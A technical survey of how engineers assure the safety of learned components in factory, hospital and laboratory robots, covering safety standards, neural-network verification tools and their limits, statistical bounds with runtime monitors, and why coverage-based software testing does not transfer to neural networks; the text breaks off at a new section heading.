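# Safety guarantees, testing and runtime supervision of learned components in factory, hospital and laboratory robots

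## Learned components in robots and what a safety guarantee is

A conventional industrial robot repeats movements that an engineer programmed step by step. Robots in factories, hospitals and laboratories increasingly also contain learning-enabled components, or learned components, whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing it as rules. One such component might be a neural network that detects people in a camera image; another might turn camera images directly into arm movements. Learned components let a robot cope with things that nobody can describe exhaustively in advance, such as the ways a crumpled bag can lie in a bin or the look of an organ through an endoscope. But because nobody has written down what a learned component will do in each situation, nobody can check it line by line before the robot starts work. Safety researchers try to replace that check with evidence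 gathered beforehand and with other parts of the robot that catch errors while it runs.

The errors do physical harm. Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, gives the example of a robot that mistakes a worker for an object to be moved. If a factory arm made this mistake while handing parts to a worker at the same bench, its gripper would close on the worker's hand. In a hospital, a robot might steer a flexible needle towards a tumour, avoiding the blood vessels that a network has marked on the scan. If the network misses a vessel in the needle's path, the needle goes through it and the patient bleeds internally. In a chemistry laboratory, an arm might carry a vial of tert-butyllithium, a reagent that catches fire in air, between instruments. If a learned grasp lands slightly off centre, the vial could slip and break, setting the bench on fire. Each of these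 accidents can happen while the camera, motors and computer all work as their makers intended.

### Where the term comes from

The term "learning-enabled component" spread through American research programmes. In August 2017, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced the Assured Autonomy programme with driverless vehicles and drones in mind (DARPA 2017). *Assured Autonomy* defines a learning-enabled component as one whose behaviour depends on background knowledge that it acquires and updates through a learning process while operating in a changing and unstructured environment. DARPA deliberately kept the definition general to cover classifiers trained on labelled examples, control policies trained by trial and error, and learned models of how a machine moves. In common use, the term also covers networks whose parameters are frozen before the robot is deployed.

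In *Assured Autonomy*, a set of slides for prospective applicants, the programme's manager, Neema (2017), wrote that existing methods could provide a safety assurance for an electronic brake operated by a driver, but not for an automatic brake in which a trained network interprets camera images and an adaptive controller decides when to act. Neema proposed "conditional evidence", in which a proof or test result counts only under stated conditions and monitors check whether those conditions still hold while the machine is running. DARPA called the aim continual assurance, meaning that engineers give a provisional assurance at design time and keep re-evaluating it in operation. Under the illustrative targets for the programme's planned end in 2022, monitors would use no more than 10 percent of the machine's resources, and the number of physical trials behind an assurance, then 10,000 to 100,000,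 would fall to a thousandth of that.

One of the funded projects, at the company Galois, planned to train networks in a way that makes them provably correct and to add software that detects and recovers from errors during operation, as Clark describes in *Providing Safety and Verification for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. In another, *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues at Vanderbilt University built a simulated emergency brake in which one learned component estimates the distance to an obstacle and a second chooses the braking force. A third network compares incoming images with the training data and raises an alarm when they differ too much. The supervisor was therefore itself a learned component, which is common in this field but somewhat awkward.

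A civilian programme followed in February 2023, when the US National Science Foundation (NSF), with the funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, invited proposals for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. The planned budget was $20 million over two years, and NSF later announced awards of $10.9 million. The call extended the vocabulary from vehicles to health care, finance and criminal justice. It acknowledged that verifying a learned component for all possible inputs may be impossible, and it excluded projects that would improve safety only as a by-product of better accuracy.

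### Perception, policy and planner

Robots use learned components in three places. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as "person, 1.2 metres away, on the left". The policy turns what the robot senses into its next movement. The task planner turns a goal, such as "prepare this sample for analysis", into a sequence of steps.

The effect of an error depends on where the learned component sits in the robot. After a perception error, software that works correctly acts on false information. An error in a learned policy directly produces a wrong movement. A planner can combine individually harmless movements into a sequence that causes an accident, for instance by heating a vial before the step that opens its vent. In surgery, developers have so far used learning mainly for perception. According to the US National Academies study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical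 Applications* (2025), they mostly apply it to single parts of an operation: identifying organs, tracking instruments, recognising which phase the surgeon has reached, or learning one skill such as suturing. Researchers have also tested automatically steered needles in a living pig.

Many policies for robot arms are trained by imitation. A person steers the arm through the task by remote control, dozens or hundreds of times, while a computer records the sensor measurements *o* and the person's command *a* at each instant. Training then adjusts the parameters of a network π until its output π(*o*) is close to *a* across the recorded pairs, in the simplest version by minimising the average of ‖π(*o*) − *a*‖². On the robot, the network computes a command from the current image, the arm moves, and the next image reflects that movement. This cycle repeats many times a second until the run (one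 attempt at the task) ends in success, failure or a timeout. The cycle creates a safety problem because a small error can move the arm to a position that no demonstration contained, where the next command is less reliable, so errors can build up over a run. A second problem is that the training objective penalises deviations of equal size equally, so a two-millimetre error in free space counts as much as a two-millimetre error that cuts into an artery.

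A vision-language-action model is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a network trained on images and text, then train it further on demonstrations from many robots and tasks. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, class these models as "robotic foundation models", which adapt to new tasks or robots with little extra engineering. OpenVLA, a publicly released model, still needs between 10 and 150 demonstrations for a new task, and the expert in their study thought 150 too many for industrial use.

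Merging perception and policy into a single network makes a robot's safety harder to check. When they are separate, an ordinary program can inspect the perception output before the arm moves. A single network that turns images into movements may not produce any intermediate description to inspect, and its possible inputs include every combination of a scene and a sentence an operator might type.

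### Safety functions and performance levels

The National Academies committee adapted its definitions of risk and safety from international standards. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, and tolerable risk is the level that society accepts in a given context. A system is safe when its risk is below that level, even though the risk is never zero.

Engineers reduce the risk by giving a machine safety functions, which are functions whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. For the factory arm, one such function is stopping when a person comes near. The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from performance level a to e, based on their average rate of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to act when needed.

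| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures, running non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| a | at least 10⁻⁵, below 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | at least 3 × 10⁻⁶, below 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | at least 10⁻⁶, below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | at least 10⁻⁷, below 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | at least 10⁻⁸, below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The figures are easier to interpret for a fleet, because no single arm will run for a thousand years. A thousand arms working around the clock accumulate 8.76 million hours a year. At level d, the fleet would have between about one and nine dangerous failures a year. A failure would injure someone only if they were in the way while the safety function was not working.

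Engineers calculate these rates largely from reliability data on sensors, relays and controllers, and account for redundancy and self-diagnosis. They assume they know what the function should do and estimate how often the hardware will stop doing it. If a detection network misses a kneeling worker while its hardware is running correctly, that doesn't count as a failure in this calculation. The National Academies committee points to a separate standard for road vehicles, ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as intended but meet situations beyond their capabilities, as is the case in most failures of learned components.

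Factories usually keep the learned component out of the safety function. The learned policy moves the arm, and a conventional laser scanner with a certified controller stops it. This works because it is easy to measure whether somebody is within a metre, and because a stationary arm is usually safe. These conditions hold less clearly for a needle next to a blood vessel or a gripper holding a reactive sample. A scanner cannot distinguish a vessel wall from the tissue around it, and stopping partway through a task may cause harm.

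### A proof, a statistical bound and a good record

People use the word "guarantee" for three quite different things.

The strictest safety guarantee is a proof. Formal verification shows mathematically that a component meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must do or never do, for every input in a stated set, including rare ones. For example, an engineer might prove that a speed limiter never passes on a command above 250 millimetres per second, whatever the policy sends. But a proof needs a specification, and one is hard to write for a learned component that must, for instance, detect people in images, because nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a person. The National Academies committee observes that an ordinary component has a written functional specification, whereas the specification of a learned one is its set of training examples.

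A statistical bound requires less, because engineers can compute it from test runs without understanding the network. An example is "with 95 percent confidence, the arm drops at most one vial in a hundred". The bound holds only for new cases of the same kind as the tested ones. A different brand of vial or a new lamp above the bench can void it without anyone noticing, and the National Academies committee notes that the bounds available for learned components rest on assumptions that are violated in practice. A bound on the average error rate also doesn't show where the errors fall. If a detector misses one worker in a thousand, the misses could be spread evenly, or they could nearly all involve people crouching behind a pallet. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, described this as a difference between professions at a webinar on the study, which Frueh reported on. He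 said that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

A good safety record, meaning a count of what has gone wrong so far, can also be very persuasive. The fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, which the committee translates into one flight a day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. That record is based on an enormous number of flights and on designs that engineers had already analysed in detail. A robot policy typically has a much shorter record, which becomes much weaker evidence when developers retrain the policy or somebody rearranges the workplace. In drone racing, a learned policy beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outperformed it once the course changed a little. Developers also cannot build up a record quickly enough to cover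 very rare accidents. DARPA judged that physical trials alone would have to number in the millions and might take decades.

Proofs, statistical bounds and operating records can support one another. An engineer can prove a property of the speed limiter, bound the error rate of the detector it relies on, and use the operating record to check whether the assumptions behind both still hold. But it matters which of the three a manufacturer means by "guaranteed safe". If the claim rests on two hundred successful runs, it covers only those runs.

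### From 97 percent to one error in a billion

Learned components fall far short of the reliability wanted in safety-critical systems. In webinar remarks that Frueh reported in October 2025, George Pappas, the engineer who chaired the National Academies committee, said that people in machine learning may be happy with a performance of 95 or 97 percent, while in safety-critical systems "we'd like errors of 10⁻⁹". The committee's text compares the same 10⁻⁹ with 97.0 percent correct answers on ImageNet, a benchmark in which software names the object in a photograph. Taken at face value, that 3 percent error rate is thirty million times the 10⁻⁹ target.

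The comparison is rough because the 97 percent, which the committee takes from a 2019 paper, is a rate per photograph, while safety standards for continuously operating machines use failures per hour. A camera that delivers 20 images a second produces 72,000 an hour, and an error rate of 3 percent would make 2,160 of them wrong. Most of those errors would do no harm, because the next image arrives a twentieth of a second later and the arm has barely moved. Errors hurt people when they persist, which they may well do, since consecutive images look almost the same. Nobody can convert one figure into the other without knowing how errors cluster in time. The target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is also stricter than most factory robots need, since level d allows a hundred to a thousand times as many. These differences probably narrow the gap, but there is little reason to think they close it.

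The committee's practical conclusion does not depend on the exact factor. The committee argues that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot bridge the gap, so engineers have to design systems that reach the required failure rate even though the learned component cannot. It suggests adding sensors of another type, mechanisms that detect faults, and components that estimate their own uncertainty in each case, so that the machine relies on them only when that uncertainty is low. Elsewhere the committee calls for learned components with a verified level of accuracy across all their operating conditions, which is harder to achieve. These are separate research programmes. The first, which designs systems to tolerate the component's errors, seems likely to be achieved sooner for robots already in use.

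### How robot models score on industrial criteria

Kube and Hadwiger, who work at Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, and Meisen, also at Wuppertal, tried to measure how much of this the developers of robot models have taken into account. They reviewed 125 publications on industrial robotics, grouped industry's requirements into eleven areas, and derived 149 yes-or-no criteria. They then scored 324 models capable of handling objects, each from the paper that introduced it. They used the language model GPT-5.1 for all 48,276 decisions, giving it one paper and one criterion at a time and instructing it to answer no unless the paper clearly supported a yes.

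The best model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, met only 18 of the 149 criteria, or 12 percent. About three quarters of the models met at least one criterion on adaptability, and about as many met one on benchmarking. Only 3.4 percent met one on safety and compliance, the lowest share of the eleven areas.

The 18 safety criteria include reproducible tests against industrial standards, a confidence score on the safety of each planned operation, safety rules that survive retraining, and independent mechanisms that can block an action. Only 11 of the 324 models met any of the criteria, and the published shares imply that all 11 are among the 50 best-scoring models overall. Of the 5,832 combinations of model and criterion, about 17 were met. The researchers also recorded how often a paper contained material relevant to a criterion, whether or not the model met it. They found material relevant to continuous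 safety evaluation with an immediate reaction to danger in 81 percent of papers, but only one model met that criterion.

To check the language model's marking, an expert independently scored three of the models and agreed with GPT-5.1 on 96.6 percent of 447 decisions. This figure overstates GPT-5.1's reliability, because nearly all the answers were no. GPT-5.1 missed 22.6 percent of the criteria that the expert considered met, so Kube and colleagues treat their scores as a lower bound. The check is weaker for safety, where it covered only 54 decisions and the expert and GPT-5.1 each answered yes only once. Still, if the pipeline missed safety criteria at the same 22.6 percent rate, the 17 would rise only to about 22.

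A bigger reservation is that the survey rates only what research papers document. A factory that installed one of these models would normally put a scanner and a certified stop around it, which researchers have no reason to describe in a paper about the policy. Low scores are therefore weak evidence that a finished installation would be dangerous, but better evidence that its builders will get little help from the model, since a supervisor cannot act on a confidence score that the model does not produce. Sirius-Fleet, which predicts anomalies while the robot is working and brings in a human to correct it, had the highest safety score, at 4 criteria out of 18.

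## Why formal proofs rarely cover learned components

A proof about a network that moves an arm near people would be valuable evidence, because it also covers inputs that no tester would think to try. Programs that prove properties of neural networks have become much faster over the past decade, but they still cover little of what learned components do in robots. Many of the networks are too large for them, but the harder problem is that nobody can write down what to prove.

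### What a verifier takes in and gives out

A verifier takes in a trained network N, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs, where Q describes behaviour that should never occur. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, write the verifier's question as

∃x: P(x) ∧ Q(N(x))

or in words: is there an input x that meets P and makes the network's output meet Q? Suppose a small network sets an arm's speed from a few distance readings. P might be "the nearest object is less than half a metre away" and Q "the commanded speed is above 250 millimetres per second". If the verifier shows that no such input exists, it has proved that the network never commands a high speed when the readings show something close. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample, which an engineer can feed to the network to confirm the fault. It may also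 run out of time and return no answer.

In robot learning, "verifier" has a looser meaning. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of roughly 150 works, uses the word for anything that judges a proposed robot action or plan, including neural networks that only score it. Because such a score is not a proof, "verifier" here means a program that proves or refutes a claim.

### A network with two units

Most verified networks consist largely of units that compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. Take a network with one input x, two such units and the output

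y = max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − x).

Suppose x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and an engineer wants to prove that y is at most 0.7. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes a range for each unit and adds the ranges. In the first unit, 2x − 1 runs from −0.2 to 0.2, so the unit's output runs from 0 to 0.2. The second unit's output runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Adding these gives a range of 0.4 to 0.8 for y, which is too wide to prove that y is at most 0.7.

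The property is still true. Below x = 0.5, the first unit outputs zero and y equals 1 − x. Above 0.5, the two terms add up to x. Either way, y stays between 0.5 and 0.6. Interval arithmetic fails to prove this because it allows both units to reach their maximum at once, although the first peaks at x = 0.6 and the second at x = 0.4.

The remedy is to split the problem at x = 0.5, where the first unit switches on. Interval arithmetic then gives a range of 0.5 to 0.6 on the left half and 0.4 to 0.7 on the right. The second range is still loose, but just narrow enough that both halves satisfy the property, which completes the proof.

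Only one unit switched within the range, so two cases were enough. Each additional unit that can switch may double the number of cases, giving up to 2ⁿ cases for n units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

Good verifiers avoid most of these splits by tracking how each unit depends on the input. For x between 0.4 and 0.6, the first unit's output is at most x − 0.4, so y is at most (x − 0.4) + (1 − x). The x terms cancel, leaving an upper bound of 0.6 without any split. The leading tools use such linear bounds and split where the bounds are too loose.

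No known method avoids the doubling in every case. Deciding whether a network can produce a forbidden output from a permitted input is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but unless P equals NP, no algorithm can quickly find one or rule one out for all networks. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs flaws in the original proof and shows that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) identifies the number of max(0, z) units as the source of the difficulty. These are worst-case results, and a particular network may be much easier to verify.

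### What current tools can prove

Each year the Verification of Neural Networks Competition runs verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

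| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller of a simulated quadrotor | 275 | The craft settles into a stable state | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten rules about turn advice, over ranges of five inputs | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label of a known image survives tiny changes in its pixels | 123 | 0 | 200 |
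| Indoor object recognition for robots | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The label survives a camera movement of, for example, 0.01 mm | 93 | 6 | 100 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label of a known photograph survives changes to some or all pixels | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner settled every problem for the largest network, VGGNet16, but only 62 percent of those for transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. The comparison is a little unfair because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer problems, had removed the easy ones and set a limit of 100 seconds for each, compared with an average of 20 minutes for VGGNet16. But transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than max(0, z), and vision-language-action models are built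 from transformers.

OpenVLA has about seven billion parameters, some 50 times as many as VGGNet16 and 90,000 times as many as the larger of the two small transformers. Even SmolVLA, a robot policy designed to be compact, has about 450 million. Corsi, Kim and Fox say such models are "far beyond the reach" of existing verifiers. That seems right for now, but verifiers may improve, as they have on the collision-avoidance problems. When researchers first posed those problems, verification took days on some and never finished on others. Three tools can now solve all 186, given less than two minutes for each.

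Verifiers also have bugs. The competition's organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. They can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, and hardly any of the transformer problems have one. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. On a set of ordinary image networks, ACT proved only 35 properties while the winner proved 127, so its perfect score on the harder transformer problems is somewhat suspect. Ladner and colleagues say one long-term goal is for every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

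### What a faster verifier would not fix

Even if a verifier could handle a network of any size in a second, an engineer who wanted to prove that an arm stops for people would still have to supply the input condition P and the output condition Q. Q is easy to express as a commanded speed of zero. P is hard because the engineer must define "a person's hand is in the way" in terms of pixels, and the hand may be gloved, half hidden behind a part, or out of focus. If anyone could write a formula that covered all such images and no others, the robot could use it to detect hands and would not need a network for that task.

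The usual specification languages do not help with this. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains that a specification combines basic statements with operators such as "always" and "until", as in "always, if a hand is in the way, the arm is stopped". The method requires a labelling function that lists which statements are true in each state of the world. A lift controller gets these labels from switches, but with a camera, the labelling function is what the network was trained to approximate. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) makes the same point about certification, which requires complete and correct specifications before operation, whereas engineers turn to AI mainly because they cannot know the full operating context in advance.

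A partial workaround is to have a second network generate the images. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a generator takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings and produces a camera image of a vehicle that far ahead. The engineer can then state the property in metres, requiring the tested network's estimate of the distance to be close to the distance given to the generator. The winner proved 8 of these 21 properties and refuted 12. But such a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so a proof about hands would not cover gloved hands if the generator never learned to produce them.

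Most researchers avoid the problem by proving robustness around known images instead. They take a photograph that a person has labelled and prove that the label stays the same when every pixel value changes by at most some small amount. For the small transformers that amount was 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. A new photograph of the same hand, taken a second later under the same lamp, will usually differ by more than one step in many pixels, and then the proof does not apply to it. The camera movement in the indoor benchmark, a hundredth of a millimetre, is likewise far smaller than the movements of a mobile robot.

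Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* and found that the provable regions around reference images were too small to cover the images in the test set. They proposed defining a region by which units inside the network are active, and could then verify a region containing 84 percent of the images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) develops the idea further. This approach enlarges the region, but the network under test determines the new boundary. An image of a hand that activates the wrong units falls outside the region, so the proof does not cover the error that matters most.

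Robots pose a difficulty that image classifiers do not, because a robot's actions change its later inputs. A proof about one command guarantees little about a run of several hundred. To cover a run, the verifier must compute all the positions the arm could reach after one step, use them as the inputs to the next, and so on. Any overestimate compounds. If each step overstates the spread of positions by 10 percent, an uncertainty of 1 millimetre grows to about 117 millimetres after 50 steps, which take two and a half seconds at 20 commands a second. By then the computed set may include a collision that could never happen, in which case the proof fails.

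Engineers can sometimes avoid this by finding a quantity that falls at every step, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. They then only need to prove that one step from any permitted state lowers the quantity. (The barrier functions used in safety filters rest on a related idea.) The quadrotor proofs in the table use this method, with six numbers as input. For a policy that works from camera images, the verifier would also have to predict the image after each movement, and there is no equation for that.

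Finally, a proof about movement holds only for the assumed model of the world. The quadrotor benchmark's designers replaced the equations of flight with a small network trained to approximate them, because that made the problem easier for the tools. The proofs therefore apply to a craft that flies exactly as this network predicts. A proof that a gripper never drops a vial would likewise assume a certain friction between rubber and glass, and a film of solvent on the glass would invalidate it. Many verifiers also assume exact real numbers, while the robot's computer rounds, so a property proved by a very small margin might fail on the robot.

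### The case for statistical guarantees

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, conclude from difficulties like these that engineers should stop aiming for absolute guarantees. In ordinary safety-critical software, they argue, it is at least possible that a program contains no faults. In a neural network faults are too easy to find for anyone to believe this, and the uncertainty of the environment makes a deterministic guarantee infeasible in practice. They propose to aim for a statement of the form

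P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

where err is the network's error rate in operation, ε the highest rate one is willing to accept, and δ the chance that the evidence misled. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it says with 95 percent confidence that at most one output in a hundred is wrong.

Bensalem and colleagues don't expect a network to achieve a useful ε on its own, so they pair it with a monitor. During development, the monitor's builder records the network's internal values for many known inputs, groups similar values and encloses each group in a box. A box is positive if the network handled its inputs correctly and negative if it did not. In operation, the monitor accepts an output if the internal values fall in a positive box and rejects it if they fall in a negative one. Rejecting every output would be safe but useless, so the aim is to accept as many as the evidence allows.

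The guarantee has two parts: a bound on the error rate inside each box, and a bound on how often future inputs will fall inside the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two to future work, but a basic version is not difficult. If the boxes do not overlap, the error rate among accepted inputs cannot exceed the highest rate in any positive box. Bounding the rate in every box takes a lot of data. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools they suggest, gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ) / 2m) from m independent samples. For a margin of 0.01 that holds in 1,000 boxes at once with 95 percent confidence, each box needs about 50,000 samples, or 50 million in all. Sharper inequalities would reduce this considerably for boxes without errors. The samples have to be new, because those used to form a box will understate its error rate.

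A more basic objection is that the uncertainty said to rule out an absolute guarantee also affects the statistical one. The probability in the formula refers to the mix of inputs the component will meet in operation, so the bound no longer applies when that mix changes. A proof has to assume which inputs can occur, but a statistical bound also has to assume how often each kind occurs.

However, the proposal has the large advantage of not needing a written specification. A person can tell whether a photograph shows a hand without being able to define a hand in pixels. For perception, then, Bensalem and colleagues are probably right that a statistical guarantee is the best available. Their general claim that deterministic guarantees are infeasible is too broad, because it overlooks components with few inputs, each with a clear physical meaning.

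### Small controllers and narrow properties

The aircraft networks in the table have five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, and the properties tested cover whole ranges of these inputs instead of tiny neighbourhoods around recorded cases. Verifiers proved three quarters of the properties and found a counterexample to each of the others.

Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, trained 300 policies to steer a flexible endoscope through a virtual colon, using a training method that restricts unsafe behaviour. They then used formal verification to identify three that were entirely safe by their criteria. This 1 percent yield is enough because the developers need only one policy that passes, and those that fail in simulation harm nobody. The result does not carry over to a real colon unless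 the tissue behaves as it does in the simulation.

Corsi, Kim and Fox try to bring such proofs to robots that run on large models. Their system, FEARL, divides the policy in two. A large model interprets the camera image and the instruction and outputs a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units takes this list and readings from a simple sensor, such as 11 laser distances, and chooses the movement. The verifier examines only the small network and checks that it is safe for every list the large model could send. For the sensor readings that the proof covers, an error by the large model therefore cannot make the small network drive at an obstacle.

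Across four simulated set-ups, the verifier certified between 79 and 99 percent of the small network's possible inputs, taking from 23 seconds to 55 minutes. For the remaining inputs, a separate program checks each movement and replaces unsafe ones. A physical wheeled robot had no collisions in 18 trials, compared with a collision rate of 28 percent without this program, but 18 trials are too few to draw strong conclusions about rare failures.

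The certificate is itself statistical because the verifier samples points within each region to save time. It targets 99.99 percent confidence that at most 0.5 percent of the certified volume is unsafe. The robot could still encounter unsafe inputs during more than 0.5 percent of its working time. If it spends most of its day in a narrow aisle, it keeps returning to the same small set of readings, and the unsafe inputs might be among them. Corsi, Kim and Fox account for this with a factor in their bound that grows as the robot's time becomes more concentrated.

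FEARL's rules cover obstacles and the edges of the workspace, which a sensor can measure directly. In a factory, a laser scanner and a certified stop already provide much of this protection. The rules do not cover hazards that a robot must recognise from images, such as a glass placed too near the edge of a table or a vessel in the path of a surgical needle. An engineer can prove that a conventional monitor around the network will block any movement towards a vessel that the network has marked, but not that the network has marked every vessel.

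## Why software test methods do not carry over to learned components

When engineers cannot prove that software is safe, they test it. For aircraft and other dangerous machines, they follow a strict routine of writing requirements, deriving tests with known right answers, measuring how much of the code the tests ran, and repeating the affected tests after every change. Some of these steps are impossible with a learned component, and others are so easy to complete that the result means little.

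### Requirements and branches

The rules for aircraft software set out the most detailed testing routine. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that engineers first check that every requirement has a test, then look for code that no test ran. Such code is a warning that a requirement is missing or that the program does something nobody asked for.

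Software test methods assume that engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement. In a conventional stop program, they can find the line that stops the arm when someone presses a button. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together, so nobody can identify the ones that make it detect a kneeling worker. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) conclude that a learned model cannot meet the tracing requirement. They still see a way to certify one at the second-lowest of aviation's five software levels, where the rules do not demand such detailed tracing, but this does not help with a component whose failure could kill someone.

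For the most critical aircraft software, the tests must also achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose an arm should stop if A, the scanner reports a person, or B, someone presses the button. Three tests are enough:

| A | B | Correct code: A or B | Faulty code: A and B | Faulty code: A only |
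|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | stops | keeps moving | stops |
| false | true | stops | keeps moving | keeps moving |
| false | false | keeps moving | keeps moving | keeps moving |

The first and third tests differ only in A, and the second and third only in B, so they show the effect of each condition separately. Together the three tests expose both faults. Two tests, one with both conditions true and one with both false, would satisfy a weaker criterion but miss the "A and B" fault. MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for n conditions, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. For 36 conditions, the minimum is 37 tests, while trying every combination takes about 69 billion, or about 22 years at 100 tests a second.

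A neural network has almost no decisions of this kind. Its code multiplies and adds numbers and replaces negative results with zero, in the same order for every input. The one comparison, "is z above zero?", has a single condition, so MC/DC only requires that it be true once and false once. A single photograph usually produces both results, because it switches some units on and leaves others off. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a finding that one randomly picked input ran all of a network's code. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which a coverage tool treats as data.

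### Neuron coverage

In 2017 researchers proposed a substitute, neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's units that at least one test pushes above a chosen threshold. The result depends heavily on the threshold. In an example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the same activations in a six-unit network give 67 percent coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17 percent with 0.75. High coverage is also easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs can bring it close to 100 percent, and that tests still find failures after that.

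Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher coverage exposes more faults by generating 2,095 test suites for eight networks, using altered images designed both to cause errors and to activate more units. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the number of errors found in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative one in 33. They add that researchers also have doubts about the link between coverage and defects in ordinary software.

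Sign-sign coverage, a criterion modelled on MC/DC, did no better. It requires pairs of tests in which one unit switches, the others in its layer do not, and a unit in the next layer switches as a result. In a small experiment with 200 test sets, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) found a correlation of −0.54 between this coverage and the share of adversarial inputs, which are inputs deliberately altered to cause an error.

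Early results for coverage had looked more favourable, probably because the test generators were already searching for adversarial inputs. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes the faults found in those studies more to that search than to coverage. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues therefore used natural images in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (2021), with four datasets and five networks. They grouped similar errors and counted each group as one fault. The number of faults did not correlate with coverage, but it did correlate with a measure of how much the test images differed from one another. This measure helps a tester choose images, but it provides no threshold at which testing is complete.

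Work on better criteria continues. Xie (2022), in *NPC*, reports that a criterion based on paths through the network responds to natural errors as well as adversarial ones. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found that adding tests can lower the score on a leading candidate, which measures how widely the units' outputs vary. If two tests give a unit outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5, although the larger suite is at least as thorough. The criterion's inventors count only tests that raise the score, but the score then changes with the order of the tests, by up to 10.42 percent in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

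The case against plain neuron coverage is strong, but it is weaker against the later criteria, partly because there is still no comprehensive benchmark of real network faults, as Kim and colleagues note. Most of these experiments also used image classifiers, and it is unclear how well their results apply to policies that move a robot arm.

### Why similar inputs can get different answers

Testers of ordinary software save effort by dividing inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the program handles in the same way. If a speed limiter correctly blocks a command of 300 millimetres per second, testers can skip 301, because both commands follow the same branch. Aghababaeyan and colleagues point out that neural networks break this assumption, because a network can handle one input correctly and fail on a neighbouring input that appears to belong to the same class.

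A tester who tries random noise will almost never find the worst-case change to an image, while someone who knows the network's weights can compute it. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose a unit multiplies each number by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. If every number changes by 1/255 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel and the sum typically moves by about 0.015. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the changes add up and the sum moves by 5.9, nearly 400 times as far, though a person would see no difference between the two altered images.

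Errors on neighbouring inputs also occur without an attacker. The National Academies committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A tester who grouped the images by animal would have tested a dog on grass and assumed that the system would also recognise a dog on snow. Training sets the boundaries between the classes, and the tester does not know where they are.

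### The missing right answer

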